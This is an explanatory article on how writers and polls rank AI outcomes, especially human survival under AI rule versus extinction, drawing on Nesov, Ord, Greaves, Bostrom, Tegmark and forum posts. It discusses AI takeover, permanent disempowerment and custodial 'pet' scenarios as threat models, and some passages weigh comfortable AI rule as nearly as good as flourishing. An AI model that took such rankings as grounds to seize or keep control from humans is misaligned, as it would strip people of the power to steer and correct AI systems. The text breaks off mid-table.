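# Ranking human survival without control above extinction in AI outcomes

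## The outcomes being ranked, and what "without control" means

People who study the long-term risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often rank the ways its development could end from best to worst. The hardest outcome to rank is one in which humans survive but lose control. Suppose AI systems took over the world's governments, armies and factories, but kept everyone alive, healthy and comfortable for as long as the species lasted. Nobody could vote the AI systems out or switch them off. Is that future nearly as bad as extinction, or nearly as good as a future that humans run themselves? Vladimir Nesov, who writes on the forum LessWrong, observed in *Levels of Doom* that readers tend to take "disempowerment" to mean either extinction or a perfectly good outcome.

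Most of the orderings use some version of four outcomes. In *flourishing*, humans keep control and the future realises much of its potential value. Control means that humans can collectively decide the large-scale course of the future and reverse earlier decisions. In *survival without control*, humans remain alive but AI systems decide that course, whatever the quality of human life. *Extinction* means no humans remain. A *suffering catastrophe*, also called an s-risk outcome, contains so much suffering that it is worse than an empty future.

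The usual route to survival without control is an AI takeover, in which AI systems that do not share human aims gain effectively all power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes another possible route, in which AI replaces human labour and thought step by step until voting and consumer choice no longer steer the economy, the culture or the state. The comfortable takeover above is a case of custodial survival, in which AI systems deliberately keep humans alive and provide for them. Permanent disempowerment is survival without control that never ends, and it includes the loss of nearly all resources beyond a small allotment.

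### Four variables in one ranking

The four outcomes differ in who is alive, how well they live, who makes decisions and what share of the available resources humans hold, so they do not fall on a single scale. Each outcome's definition specifies only some of these things.

| Outcome | Who is alive | How well they live | Who decides | Human share of resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | Humans, perhaps with successors | Well | Humans | Enough to realise much of the future's value |
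| Survival without control | At least some humans | Open | AI systems | Open; tiny in permanent disempowerment |
| Extinction | No humans, though perhaps other minds | Open for those other minds | No humans | None |
| Suffering catastrophe | Open | Terribly, on the whole | Open | Open |

The open cells mean that the outcomes overlap. A suffering catastrophe could befall humans under AI rule, or other minds after humans have died out. The outcomes also don't cover every case. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discusses an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to rule the whole world forever. Humans are alive under this regime but a few of them decide everything, so it is neither flourishing nor rule by AI systems.

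The comfortable takeover differs from flourishing mainly in the last two columns and from extinction in all four. People who care mostly about how humans live will therefore rank it close to flourishing, while those who care mostly about who steers the future, and with how much of the universe's matter and energy, will rank it well below.

### Existential catastrophe does not require extinction

These discussions usually rely on the term "existential catastrophe", meaning the permanent destruction of most of humanity's potential, by extinction or otherwise. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* traces the related term "existential risk" to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His later and better-known definition covers both the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth and "the permanent and drastic destruction of its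 potential for desirable future development". In *The precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Greaves considers the two definitions essentially equivalent, since an extinct species has no potential left and Ord omits extinction only because mentioning it would be redundant.

Both definitions cover futures in which everyone survives. Ord sorts existential catastrophes by what gets locked in, meaning made very unlikely ever to change. This could be a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or what he calls an unrecoverable dystopia, "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form". People in such a dystopia need not be miserable. Convergence Analysis quotes him as saying that freezing civilisation in its present state would qualify if humanity's potential greatly exceeds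 it. Ord compares this to parents who choose not to educate their child, who does not suffer now but may already be locked into a bad life. He also allows for dystopias that people want, such as a world where people never notice some grave injustice.

Some extinctions may also not count as existential catastrophes under these definitions. Ord includes successors to *Homo sapiens* in "humanity". Greaves argues that if AI systems replaced humans as the dominant species, this need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided the AI systems had the intelligence and the capacity for experience that made humans matter. So some futures full of living humans are existential catastrophes, while some futures with no humans at all may not be.

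An outcome can count as permanent even if there is a small chance of recovery. Greaves imagines a global dictatorship that will very probably last until humanity dies out but has about a 1 percent chance of being overthrown. She thinks it should still count as an existential catastrophe, and Ord likewise allows for a remote chance of recovery.

It takes a further argument to show that losing control to AI systems would be an existential catastrophe. The final premise of the argument in Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) is that the permanent and unintentional disempowerment of nearly all humans would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith grants that one can question this premise. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) presents the same argument with "Disempowerment" and "Catastrophe" as separate steps, so a reader can accept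 the first and reject the second. He notes that one might reject the second because humanity's replacements could be wiser and more numerous than humans. Several kinds of disempowerment could also fall well short of an existential catastrophe.

### Two senses of disempowerment

Thorstad draws that last point from Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, which separates three conditions. Domination is illegitimate power over people. A basketball coach's power over the players is legitimate, and does not disempower them, because the coach uses it with their consent and for their good. Incapacitation is the loss of the capacity to build a decent life from day to day, with food, shelter, company and something worth doing. Disenfranchisement is the loss of human influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

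Survival without control is disenfranchisement by definition, but it may or may not bring incapacitation. Bales points out that an AI system could become rich and hire people to work for it, and could protect itself by barring them from a few dangerous technologies, much as governments already do. People's daily lives might be no worse. He expects more trouble from AI systems whose goals span long timescales and huge quantities of resources, because they would gain from extracting all useful human labour and suppressing even slight interference.

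Futures in which daily life remains tolerable also differ from one another in ways the word "disempowerment" obscures. In one kind, humans run their own affairs and their culture develops in its own direction, but nearly everything beyond their allotment belongs to AI systems, and the stars stay out of reach forever. Nesov, in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, thinks something like this is a likely result of the current course of AI development. He puts the reachable universe at about 4 billion galaxies, so even an entire galaxy would be one four-billionth of it, though people could live very well on much less. They could also live without interference. Nesov notes that physics governs every atom in a human body without coercing anybody's will, and that a superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than any human) could likewise set the limits of a world without dictating what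 happens inside them.

Computation takes matter, so with the small allotment people would have in that future, no human mind could ever grow to the level of the AI systems in charge. In the very distant future, when usable matter and energy run short everywhere, human lives and human civilisation would also end sooner than they would with a larger allotment.

In the other kind of future, AI systems directly shape human life, deciding what people may become and perhaps what they want. *Levels of Doom* suggests that AI systems might let a few humans grow more powerful but only in ornamental roles, forbid them to move their minds onto faster hardware, or leave them to die of old age against their will. A gentler version appears in the novella *Friendship Is Optimal*, which the essay *varieties of doom* discusses at length. A superintelligence instructed to satisfy people's values "through friendship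 and ponies" uploads them into a cartoon world and creates friends to suit each one. These friends are full persons who exist only to fill out somebody else's life.

Both kinds of future are survival without control, because in neither do humans decide the large-scale course of events. But humans lose different things in each, so the remedies differ. More galaxies would not help people whose keepers choose their friends and ambitions, and a promise of non-interference would not give humans more galaxies.

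### Three difficult cases

One possible outcome is a comfortable reserve, in which AI systems leave humans the Earth, meet their needs and use the rest of the reachable universe for their own purposes. This is custodial survival, and also permanent disempowerment if it never ends. The inhabitants are disenfranchised but not incapacitated. Whether the AI systems also dominate them depends on whether the mere ability to interfere counts as domination, which political philosophers dispute. Bales thinks systems this powerful would plausibly have that ability even if they never used it. Under Ord's definition, the reserve is an existential catastrophe if humanity could otherwise have achieved vastly more. Someone who sees little value in spreading across the galaxies could accept the definition and still deny that the reserve meets it.

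A population that exists only as stored records is harder to classify. In the discussion below *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov suggests that AI systems in a hurry to build industry on Earth might find that it takes the fewest resources to digitise everyone, then upload or physically rebuild them at a more convenient time. Until then, nobody is living well or badly. If the AI systems do bring people back, this was a long interruption. If they never do, the result is extinction, even though the records could have been used to reverse it. A superintelligence even less willing to spend resources on humans could skip the scanning, let everyone die, and restart the species later from genetic data and Internet archives, with AI systems posing as the first generation of humans. Nesov concludes that this would kill the people now living but preserve the future of humanity.

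A commenter on *Levels of Doom* recalled a poll about a world where everyone alive today lives happily and dies of old age, but no more babies are born. In that world, the species ends although nobody dies early. "Humans survive" can therefore refer to the people alive today or to the species, and either can survive without the other.

In the third case, AI systems keep a small colony of perhaps a few hundred people as a specimen after the other eight billion have died. One commenter on Nesov's essay proposed that an AI system might preserve humans to show possible alien trading partners, or its own later versions, that it can be trusted. The colony counts as survival without control, and also as custodial survival, because the AI systems maintain it on purpose. But for nearly everyone alive at the time of the takeover, this outcome is no different from extinction, so anyone who ranks survival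 above extinction needs to specify how many people survive.

### Order and distance

An *ordinal* ranking gives only the order of the outcomes, while a *cardinal* ranking also gives the distances between them. Suppose Ana values flourishing at 100, custodial survival at 90 and extinction at 0, while Ben values them at 100, 2 and 0. Their ordinal rankings are identical, but they would choose differently between certain custodial survival and a coin toss that brings flourishing on heads and extinction on tails. The toss has an expected value of 50 for both, so Ana would take custodial survival and Ben would toss the coin.

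Existential catastrophe is a cardinal notion, which is easy to miss. Greaves makes this explicit by using extinction as the yardstick. In simplified form, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V] − E[V given C] > α × (E[V] − E[V given X])

where V is the value of the future, E[V] is its expected (probability-weighted average) value, X is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, and α is some large fraction. Greaves suggests that α might be 90 percent, though 50 percent would also be reasonable. On the left is what the event costs, and on the right is a large part of what extinction would cost.

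Suppose that before any takeover the future has an expected value of 60 on both Ana's scale and Ben's. On Ben's scale, custodial survival destroys 58 of those 60 points, about 97 percent, so it is an existential catastrophe at either threshold. On Ana's scale, it is worth 30 points more than the expected value, so the takeover is good news. Calling survival without control an existential catastrophe therefore places it fairly close to extinction, but one can still rank it above extinction, as Ben does.

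A threshold also excludes some enormous losses. An event that destroyed 40 percent of the future's expected value, for example, would fall below both of Greaves's figures. *Beyond Existential Risk*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues against dividing futures into two groups in this way, partly because events short of existential catastrophe can also have effects that last for an astronomically long time.

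### What people mean by "doom"

Casual discussion tends to reduce these outcomes to one number, "p(doom)", the probability that AI brings about doom. "Doom" can mean either disempowerment or extinction, and it often leaves open the date at which the outcome should be judged. Nesov tries to separate the word's meanings by using three levels: eutopia, disempowerment and extinction. In an interview recorded in August 2025, the computer scientist David Duvenaud gave a probability for doom in the sense of the destruction of much of what humanity values, which does not require anyone to die. Others mean only extinction. "Existential risk" is also used inconsistently. Convergence Analysis found people using it when they meant only extinction, and years later Akova (2026), in *Not all extinctions are equal*, was still pointing out that the two differ.

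*Varieties of doom* divides doom into seven layers, some less bad than death and some worse. Its writer used to give a 12 percent chance of doom in private conversation, with the caveat that the word combined several ideas, and eventually stopped giving a public figure. One layer is a widespread sense of human inferiority in a world where machines do everything better, including friendship. Another is death at the hands of an AI successor species. Within that layer, the essay distinguishes a successor with a humanlike temperament from a machine that turns all matter into meaningless squiggles. The writer would value the humanlike successor's colonisation of the universe at perhaps 70 percent of what humans could have achieved.

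A p(doom) is hard to interpret without a definition of "doom". Two people who are certain that humanity will end up in a comfortable reserve could report 0 and 100 percent, depending on whether they count that as doom. An estimate of 50 percent might also reflect entirely different expectations from one person to another.

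## Published rankings of AI outcomes

Few people have written out a full ranking of AI outcomes, and most of those who have did it in forum posts. They rank outcomes by different criteria, such as the quality of human life, the number of deaths or the room humans have left to grow. The choice of criteria largely determines how high human survival without control ranks.

### Ranking by quality of life

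The most detailed ranking, with twelve places, is *Ranking the endgames of AI development*, a forum post. Its author once believed that humanity would either align AI (make it reliably pursue what humans want) and live happily ever after, or fail and die. The post replaces those two endings with a tree of yes-or-no questions. The author ranked the outcomes at the ends of the branches by personal preference, which the post describes as largely utilitarian and based on how well the average person lives.

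| Place | Outcome | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ASI eutopia | A few firms run aligned AI on values that society chooses, with care for animals and perhaps for AI systems |
| 2 | Decentralised ASI | Many people or groups each control a superintelligence |
| 3 | No ASI | Humanity chooses not to build superintelligence, or cannot |
| 4 | Semi-aligned ASI | As in 1st place, but only humans benefit, and factory farms may continue |
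| 5 | ASI aligned to creators | The company or government that built the AI controls it almost alone |
| 6 | Misaligned AI without takeover | AI does not share human aims but refrains from taking over |
| 7 | AI takeover with positive externalities | AI takes over, and people live better than in 2025 |
| 8 | AI tyranny | AI takes over, and people live worse than in 2025 |
| 9 | Major catastrophe | A disaster keeps technology below its present level for at least a century |
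| 10 | Everyone dies | AI takes over, and the population falls by more than 99.9 percent |
| 11 | S-risk | AI takes over, and most people would rather be dead |
| 12 | Hyper risk | AI deliberately maximises human suffering |

Survival without control appears both above and below extinction on this list. The author defines a takeover as AI controlling the planet's resources while humans have no means of regaining control. If more than 99.9 percent of the population disappears within a century, the takeover ranks 10th. Otherwise, it ranks 11th if no more than half of the people left would prefer being alive to being dead. If most would prefer to be alive, it ranks 7th or 8th, depending on whether life is on average better than it was in 2025. These preferences are the ones people would have on careful reflection, so an AI system could not pass the test by drugging everyone. Hyper risk has its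 own branch, in which programmers solve alignment but accidentally flip a minus sign in the AI's goal, which the author considers extremely unlikely.

These cut-offs have some strange effects. A tenth of a percent of eight billion people is eight million, so the specimen colony of a few hundred people would count as "everyone dies". A takeover that killed 99 percent of humanity would leave 80 million survivors, and it could rank 7th if they lived well. The test of whether people would prefer to be alive is just as abrupt, since a world where 51 percent are glad to be alive ranks above extinction and an almost identical world where 49 percent are glad ranks below it.

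The author accepts that the categories overlap in value, and readers found cases that fit several categories. One commenter would put the pony world of *Friendship Is Optimal* in 7th place but saw arguments for 8th, 10th and 11th. The author replied that people in a 7th-, 8th- or 11th-place world might struggle to tell which one they were in, because misinformation would be widespread.

Average quality of life can't fully explain the order, though. In the 5th-ranked outcome, most of society has little or no say over the AI, and how well people live depends on the values of whoever built it. A cruel builder could make life much worse than a benevolent AI takeover would, yet the takeover ranks two places lower. Every takeover also ranks below every future without one, except major catastrophe. The author seems to give some weight to humans being in charge, even if only a few of them are, but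 does not argue for it separately. The 6th placing, misaligned AI that never takes over, troubled the author most.

### Why a recoverable disaster ranks below tyranny

Major catastrophe, which covers nuclear war, engineered pandemics and severe climate change, is an odd choice for 9th place, just below AI tyranny. Survivors of a catastrophe might rebuild, whereas people under the tyranny by definition cannot regain control. Ord's definition of existential catastrophe would suggest the opposite order, since humanity keeps most of its potential if it recovers from a disaster.

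A commenter similarly objected that major catastrophe is an event and not a trajectory, because the survivors could recover and reach one of the other outcomes, or decline into extinction or mass suffering. The author agreed that it was "a bit of an outlier in terms of stability" and had been picturing a disaster that returns humanity to the Middle Ages. The author added that many of the twelve outcomes would dominate the next few centuries or the next millennium rather than last forever.

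The order makes more sense over a horizon that short. In a hypothetical example, an average year of human life is worth 40 points under the tyranny. After the catastrophe, it is worth 10 points for the first 300 years and 100 points from then on. Over the first 200 years, the tyranny is ahead by 8,000 points to 2,000. The totals are equal after 450 years, and over a thousand years the catastrophe is ahead by 73,000 to 40,000. The post is about endgames 100 to 200 or more years away, a period in which the tyranny may well come out ahead. A reader who cares about the next million years would probably swap the two if recovery was likely enough.

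The paper gives a reason to think such distant states can be ranked. Human societies have risen and fallen throughout history, but by then science may be close to its limits, and a superintelligence with stable values would keep the quality of human life steady. This reasoning applies much better to the tyranny than to the catastrophe, in which there may be no superintelligence.

### Asking people where doom begins

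Another way to rank outcomes is to lay them out in order and ask people which ones they would call doom. A poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good with their time and money, did this in December 2025. The organiser was Denkenberger, who had run *Polls on De/Accelerating AI* (2025) on the same forum that August. Respondents saw eleven scenarios, from worst to mildest, and marked the mildest one that they would still consider doom:

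1. A suffering catastrophe.
2. Human extinction.
3. AI keeps about a thousand people alive in a space station forever.
4. AI overheats the Earth while expanding into space but saves about a thousand people in a bunker, and humans eventually repopulate the planet.
5. AI freezes humans before the Earth overheats and revives them once it has recovered.
6. AI takes control amid a catastrophe that kills, say, 10 percent of people.
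7. AI causes a catastrophe of the same size but does not take control.
8. AI takes control without bloodshed and uses a surveillance state to prevent rival AI and human expansion into space, while human welfare otherwise rises rapidly.
9. AI does the same with a light touch.
10. No group becomes worse off, some people become very rich, and humans control expansion into space.
11. The welfare of every group rises dramatically, inequality grows much larger, and humans control expansion into space.

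Twenty-one people answered, and about 80 percent of them did not consider disempowerment to be doom. Respondents also estimated probabilities, assuming that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as humans across the board. Twelve people estimated the chance of a catastrophe with mass loss of life, and their median answer was 15 percent. The median was also 15 percent for disempowerment without mass loss of life and for doom overall. The median answer for how high the probability of doom would have to be to make developing AGI unacceptable was 1 percent. Only five to seven people answered each of these last three questions.

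One respondent put disempowerment without mass death at 60 percent and catastrophe much lower, so this person's p(doom) would be either modest or well over half, depending on whether doom includes disempowerment. The median respondent did not count disempowerment as doom, so the median for doom was no higher than the median for catastrophe.

These results are weak evidence. Eighty percent of 21 respondents is about 17 people, and even if the 21 had been chosen at random, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 60 to 90 percent. They were not, because respondents chose to take part, and the organiser thought a few had come from LessWrong. Enthusiasm for AI among the forum's readers probably doesn't explain their reluctance to call disempowerment "doom", however. In the August poll, 60 percent of the 39 votes were for never building AGI, pausing immediately, or pausing once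 AI crossed some threshold.

The order of the scenarios is another problem, and Denkenberger warned that not everyone would agree with it. The scale treats a bloodless AI takeover as milder than a catastrophe that kills 10 percent of people but leaves humans in control. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term potential might well think the reverse. One respondent called even the bloodless takeover doom, because it would greatly reduce the expected value of the long-term future. Since the single scale ranks the 10 percent catastrophe as worse, that answer also labels the catastrophe as doom, whatever the respondent thinks of it.

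Another commenter rejected the middle of the scale, arguing that powerless people who are in the way of the powerful end up dead. Denkenberger replied that the question was about what people consider doom, not how likely each scenario is. On likelihood, one respondent estimated that sparing the Earth from overheating would delay an AI's expansion into space by about a month and sacrifice roughly one part in a trillion of the value at stake.

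### Ranking by room to grow

Nesov's *Levels of Doom* ranks three outcomes from best to worst: eutopia, disempowerment and extinction. Humanity survives in the first two. The boundary between eutopia and disempowerment is harder to draw. Nesov bases it on whether biological humans have the resources and freedom to become far more capable themselves, with "no hard ceiling on relevance in the long run", rather than on comfort or happiness.

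This condition requires that people be able to direct their own growth, so a programme of improvements that AI systems design and impose would not be enough. Nobody has to take up the opportunity, and those who stay as they are, or take their time, should still have reasonable resources. Nesov expects some of the humans who do grow to help ensure this, because they would consider it good. Reaching the top could be as hard as becoming a world-class success is today, as long as nothing rules it out permanently.

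Nesov's eutopia therefore doesn't quite match flourishing as defined earlier. It allows ordinary humans to have very little influence over events, provided that beings who started out as humans could eventually have a lot. But a wonderful life under AI rule with a permanent ceiling would count as disempowerment. On the twelve-place list, such a life would rank 7th because its inhabitants would be better off than people in 2025.

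Nesov separates the levels partly because arguments about one often don't address another. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on AI risk, usually argues that superintelligence would cause extinction. Nesov thinks that if AI systems cared about humanity just enough to preserve it, many of the same arguments would still imply that disempowerment or worse is nearly inevitable. Objecting that AI would probably spare humans therefore doesn't answer anyone who considers disempowerment about as serious as extinction. However, many people today feel both powerless and fine, so they see little difference between disempowerment and eutopia. Nesov accepts that not everyone will find disempowerment undesirable, so he wants campaigns against extinction to stay focused on extinction.

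His ranking and the others so far are ordinal. Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger group futures into "value bins" by how good they are, which comes closer to a cardinal scale.

### Scenarios without a ranking

Some well-known lists of AI futures are not ranked. The physicist Max Tegmark described twelve futures in *Life 3.0*, and Conn (2017) summarised them in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*. In three of them, humans clearly survive without control. Under a *benevolent dictator*, everybody knows that AI runs society and enforces strict rules, but most people approve. A *protector god* maximises human happiness but intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling of being in control, and it hides so well that many doubt it exists. A *zookeeper* keeps some humans around, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate.

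The protector god is hard to place in any ranking based on how people experience their lives. Its subjects feel in control and are as happy as the AI can make them, so they would not report any loss. On the twelve-place list, this would count as a takeover and rank 7th. Nesov would want to know whether the hidden AI ever let anyone become its equal.

In Tegmark's *gatekeeper* scenario, a superintelligence interferes as little as it can while preventing anyone from building another. People have robot helpers and can merge with machines, but technological progress is blocked forever. It is debatable whether humans have lost control, since they might run nearly everything else. Two other scenarios end with AI systems replacing humanity, so they would rank equally if only the number of survivors counted. In *conquerors*, the AI systems get rid of humans as a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources.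 In *descendants*, they give humans a graceful exit, and the last people feel as proud as parents whose child has surpassed them.

SuperSummary, a study guide to the book, reports that Tegmark never says which scenario he prefers. He did ask his readers, and published the first 14,866 responses in *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017). The questions included whether they wanted superintelligence, who should control it and which of the twelve futures they preferred. The respondents volunteered, as in the forum poll, though there were about 700 times as many. Asking people for their favourite future also doesn't show how they rank the bad ones. Hardly anyone would choose the zookeeper as an ideal society, whether or not they preferred it to the conquerors.

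Even grouping the scenarios depends on what matters to the person doing it. The consultancy Innovation Vista's summary of the book groups the zookeeper with the protector god and the benevolent dictator as friendly AI that wants to coexist peacefully with humans. Someone who grouped the scenarios by how humans live in them would presumably place the zookeeper elsewhere.

*Five Worlds of AI*, by the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak, includes no future in which humans survive unhappily under superintelligence. Only two of its five futures involve AI that improves itself without needing humans. In "Singularia", AI systems act towards humans "like benevolent gods", provide unlimited abundance and create a utopia. In "Paperclipalypse", they cause human extinction, out of hostility or indifference. AI systems hold the power in both, so control does not distinguish the two. Aaronson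 and Barak say they are concentrating on extreme cases, and they allow for mixtures. They suggest that if humanity were heading for Singularia, regulation would presumably be unnecessary, except perhaps to speed AI up. Nesov would classify Singularia as disempowerment unless its humans could grow without limit.

Isaac Grosof, commenting on the essay, wanted yet another dividing line, based on whether any beings, human or not, go on to have interesting and joyful lives. By that test, a future without humans could belong with Singularia.

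### Humans as pets

Researchers often compare humans living comfortably under AI rule to pets or zoo animals. The mathematician Claude Shannon told *Omni* magazine that he pictured a time when humans would be to robots "what dogs are to humans". TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon* interprets this as a vision of companionship and loyalty, although its headline calls the remark a warning.

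Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, comes closest to recommending such a relationship, though he compares humans to babies, not pets. He wants developers to give AI systems something like maternal instincts. In August 2025 remarks reported by LADbible, he called this "the only good outcome" and added, "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me". He chose the comparison because, he said, a baby and its mother are the only model we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. But although a baby gets its mother to do things, it doesn't decide where the family lives, so a world of AI mothers could easily be custodial survival.

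The philosopher Rob Sparrow considers the status of a pet unacceptable, however good the care. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, he draws on the work of Philip Pettit, for whom freedom requires a certain kind of equality. Sparrow argues that a superintelligence's power to interfere in people's choices without regard to their interests would make them unfree, even if the AI were benevolent and never used that power. "The pets of kind owners are still pets", he writes. His objection also applies to the future that Nesov describes, in which AI systems set the limits of the human world and leave people alone within them.

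Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher at the University of Louisville, distinguishes several bad outcomes in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*. In existential risk, everyone is dead, and in suffering risk, everyone wishes they were dead. In "ikigai risk", named after the Japanese word for a sense of purpose, people lose the meaning they found in work that machines now do better. He also objects to futures in which humans are safe and alive but decide nothing: "We're like animals in a zoo." He doesn't rank these four outcomes, but says he sees no good long-term outcome from building superintelligence.

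In the same interview, Yampolskiy describes his own proposal to give each person a private virtual universe where they can do whatever they like while "someone else takes care of your needs", which is close to custodial survival. His main objection is that nobody could guarantee it, because the AI would have to remain safe forever without a single mistake. By September 2026, he was calling for a permanent ban on general superintelligence, saying on the podcast The Great Simplification that "there is no reason to create a replacement for humanity".

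Hinton's disagreement with Sparrow and Yampolskiy is partly about which options are available. Hinton compares AI that parents humans with AI that replaces them, and the first is clearly better. Sparrow and Yampolskiy also consider never building superintelligence, which is third on the twelve-place list and well above any takeover. So they can disagree with Hinton without thinking that life as a pet is worse than extinction. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, also rejects such a narrow choice. In a November 2026 post that Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes, he wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI".

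Humans could hand over control to AI without being forced to, or even deciding to. In *Will You Be AI's Pet?*, a Gresham College lecture, Jones (2026) compares his happy, well-fed dogs with their wolf ancestors. Wolves that lingered near human campfires gained warmth and scraps, and over many generations their descendants became dogs. "Domestication traded freedom for security", Jones says. He notes that cats also live alongside humans but keep more independence. His comparison suggests that humans could hold several positions between running the world and living as dogs do, which a single category for AI rule would hide.

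The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer distinguishes good care from alignment by imagining humans who serve ants. He considers the humans aligned with the ants if they do what the ants would want, by the ants' own concepts, rather than what humans think is good for ants. By this standard, an AI that acted as a kind zookeeper could give people excellent lives and still be misaligned.

### Where the orderings agree

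Every ranking that includes both outcomes places comfortable life under AI rule above extinction, and the two that include a suffering catastrophe place it last. The three explicit orderings come from closely connected online forums whose members read one another, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it may look. The rankings differ mainly on how close comfortable AI rule comes to the best outcome. Some people consider it a utopia, some a middling result and some a status to refuse, depending largely on whether they judge it by how people live or by what people can decide and become.

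| Source | What separates the outcomes | Comfortable life under AI rule | Extinction | Suffering catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ranking the endgames of AI development* | Share of people who survive, whether most prefer to be alive, and life compared with 2025 | 7th of 12 | 10th | 11th and 12th |
| Effective Altruism Forum poll | The organiser's order, with each respondent marking where doom begins | 3rd and 4th of 11; not doom for about 80 percent | 10th | 11th |
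| *Levels of Doom* | Survival, then freedom to grow without a ceiling | 2nd of 3 if there is a ceiling | 3rd | Not listed |
| Aaronson and Barak | How superintelligent AI treats humans | Utopia | Doom | Not listed |
| Tegmark's scenarios, in Conn's summary | No ranking | Benevolent dictator and protector god | Conquerors, descendants and self-destruction | Not listed |
| Hinton, in LADbible | Whether AI cares for humans as a mother would | The only good outcome | The alternative | Not discussed |
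| Sparrow, in *Friendly AI will still be our master* | Whether AI has the power to interfere at will | Unacceptable | Not compared | Not compared |

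## Why survival without control is placed above extinction, and by how much

The usual order, with survival without control above extinction, rests on an argument that few people write out in full. It compares two endings of the same AI takeover, one in which the AI systems keep humans alive and one in which they don't, and it has four premises:

1. The survivors' lives are worth living.
2. Their deaths would be a great harm.
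3. Keeping them alive costs nothing else of comparable value.
4. While humans survive, they may one day regain control.

The first premise fails if life under AI rule is so bad that survival is worse than extinction. It is most likely to hold for custodial survival, where AI systems provide for people.

The second premise gives little reason to rank cases like the specimen colony above extinction, because nearly everybody alive today dies in them anyway. A second objection is that eight billion deaths, though terrible, would be a tiny part of what is at stake if the future could contain vastly more people than are alive today.

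The third premise looks secure, because humans need so little compared with what an expanding AI could use, unless AI minds have lives as good as human ones and need far less matter and energy. In that case, the resources that support humans could support many more AI minds, and someone who simply adds up all the good lives would have to rank extinction slightly above custody.

Humans may also never regain control, but the ranking doesn't depend on the premise that they might. The other three premises would put survival above extinction even if the AI systems ruled forever. A chance of recovery makes the gap larger.

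### The interests of people now alive

Premise 2 matters most to anyone who judges outcomes by what happens to people who already exist. Bostrom calls this the person-affecting perspective in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). The impersonal perspective also counts people whose existence depends on what we do now.

Bostrom uses the person-affecting perspective to ask whether building superintelligence is worth the risk. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without it. If it goes well, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let x be the probability that launching superintelligence immediately kills everyone. Launching it raises life expectancy if

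(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 percent. A more general version allows for the quality of life:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after it.

The formula counts only death as a disaster. It has no term for who governs during the 1,400 years, so a takeover by AI systems that gave everyone the same medicine would count as a success. Losing control could matter only by lowering q₁. If life under AI rule were about 90% as good as life under human control, for example, custodial survival would be worth 0.9 of flourishing. On the same scale, the 40 years that people can expect today would be worth about 0.03 at most. Custodial survival with such medicine would therefore also score higher than never building superintelligence, even though that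 outcome is four places above the best takeover on the twelve-place list.

Adding up life-years in this way has uncomfortable results. A 97 percent chance that everyone dies and the certain death of 97 percent of people leave the same expected number of life-years, though many people would find the second much harder to justify. People born later don't count, so a species that dies out happily after the present generation ranks as high as one that lasts a million years. Bostrom doesn't endorse the person-affecting perspective as the whole truth. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he described it as a possible caucus in a "moral parliament", in which several moral views share the decision.

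### The total value of the long future

From the impersonal perspective, custody can look almost worthless. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a misaligned superintelligence that conserves humans "as we have done with giant pandas" but creates a future of almost no value, and counts this as an existential catastrophe. If value grows in proportion to resources, and only what humans do with them counts, custody is worth roughly the share of the universe that humans keep. One billionth, about four galaxies by Nesov's count, would be a generous share. A reserve on Earth would be far smaller.

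But value may not grow in proportion to resources. *Beyond Existential Risk* also considers theories on which the value of an outcome is

V = f(v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ)

where each v is one individual's wellbeing and f always rises but never passes some ceiling. Beyond a certain point, extra happy lives add very little. The essay tests this idea with a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at any time, all wonderfully happy and free, on an unspoiled Earth or beyond it. Intuitively, nobody should give up a guarantee of this utopia for a 0.1 percent chance of something even better and a 99.9 percent chance of painless extinction. If that is right, the utopia must be worth at least a thousandth of the best possible future. A custodial world with as many people, equally happy, might come close to the same value, which would be a million times the one-billionth estimate. How close depends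 on how much of the utopia's value comes from its inhabitants' freedom.

Setting the value of extinction at zero is also questionable. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) estimates that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not eventually build a civilisation. It gives about even odds that aliens would otherwise settle this part of the universe. Together, these estimates leave about a 25 percent chance that the region would stay empty. If the replacement civilisation would be as good as a human one, preventing human extinction is worth about 75 percent less than it would be if the region were certain to stay empty.

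The usual order can reverse when the extinction has nothing to do with AI. A pandemic that kills every human leaves the Earth and the stars to whoever comes next, who would inherit much less from an AI system that keeps humans comfortable on Earth while filling the galaxies with worthless machinery. Someone who cares only about the total value of the long future could therefore prefer the pandemic. If the same AI system would expand whether or not it spared humans, and its own activities have no value, sparing them is still better.

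### A worked example

In this illustration with invented values, flourishing is worth 1 and extinction 0 on two scales, one measuring value to people now alive and the other measuring the share of the long future's potential that is achieved. Custodial survival is worth 0.9 on the first scale and one billionth on the second.

| | People now alive | Long future |
|---|---|---|
| Value of flourishing | 1 | 1 |
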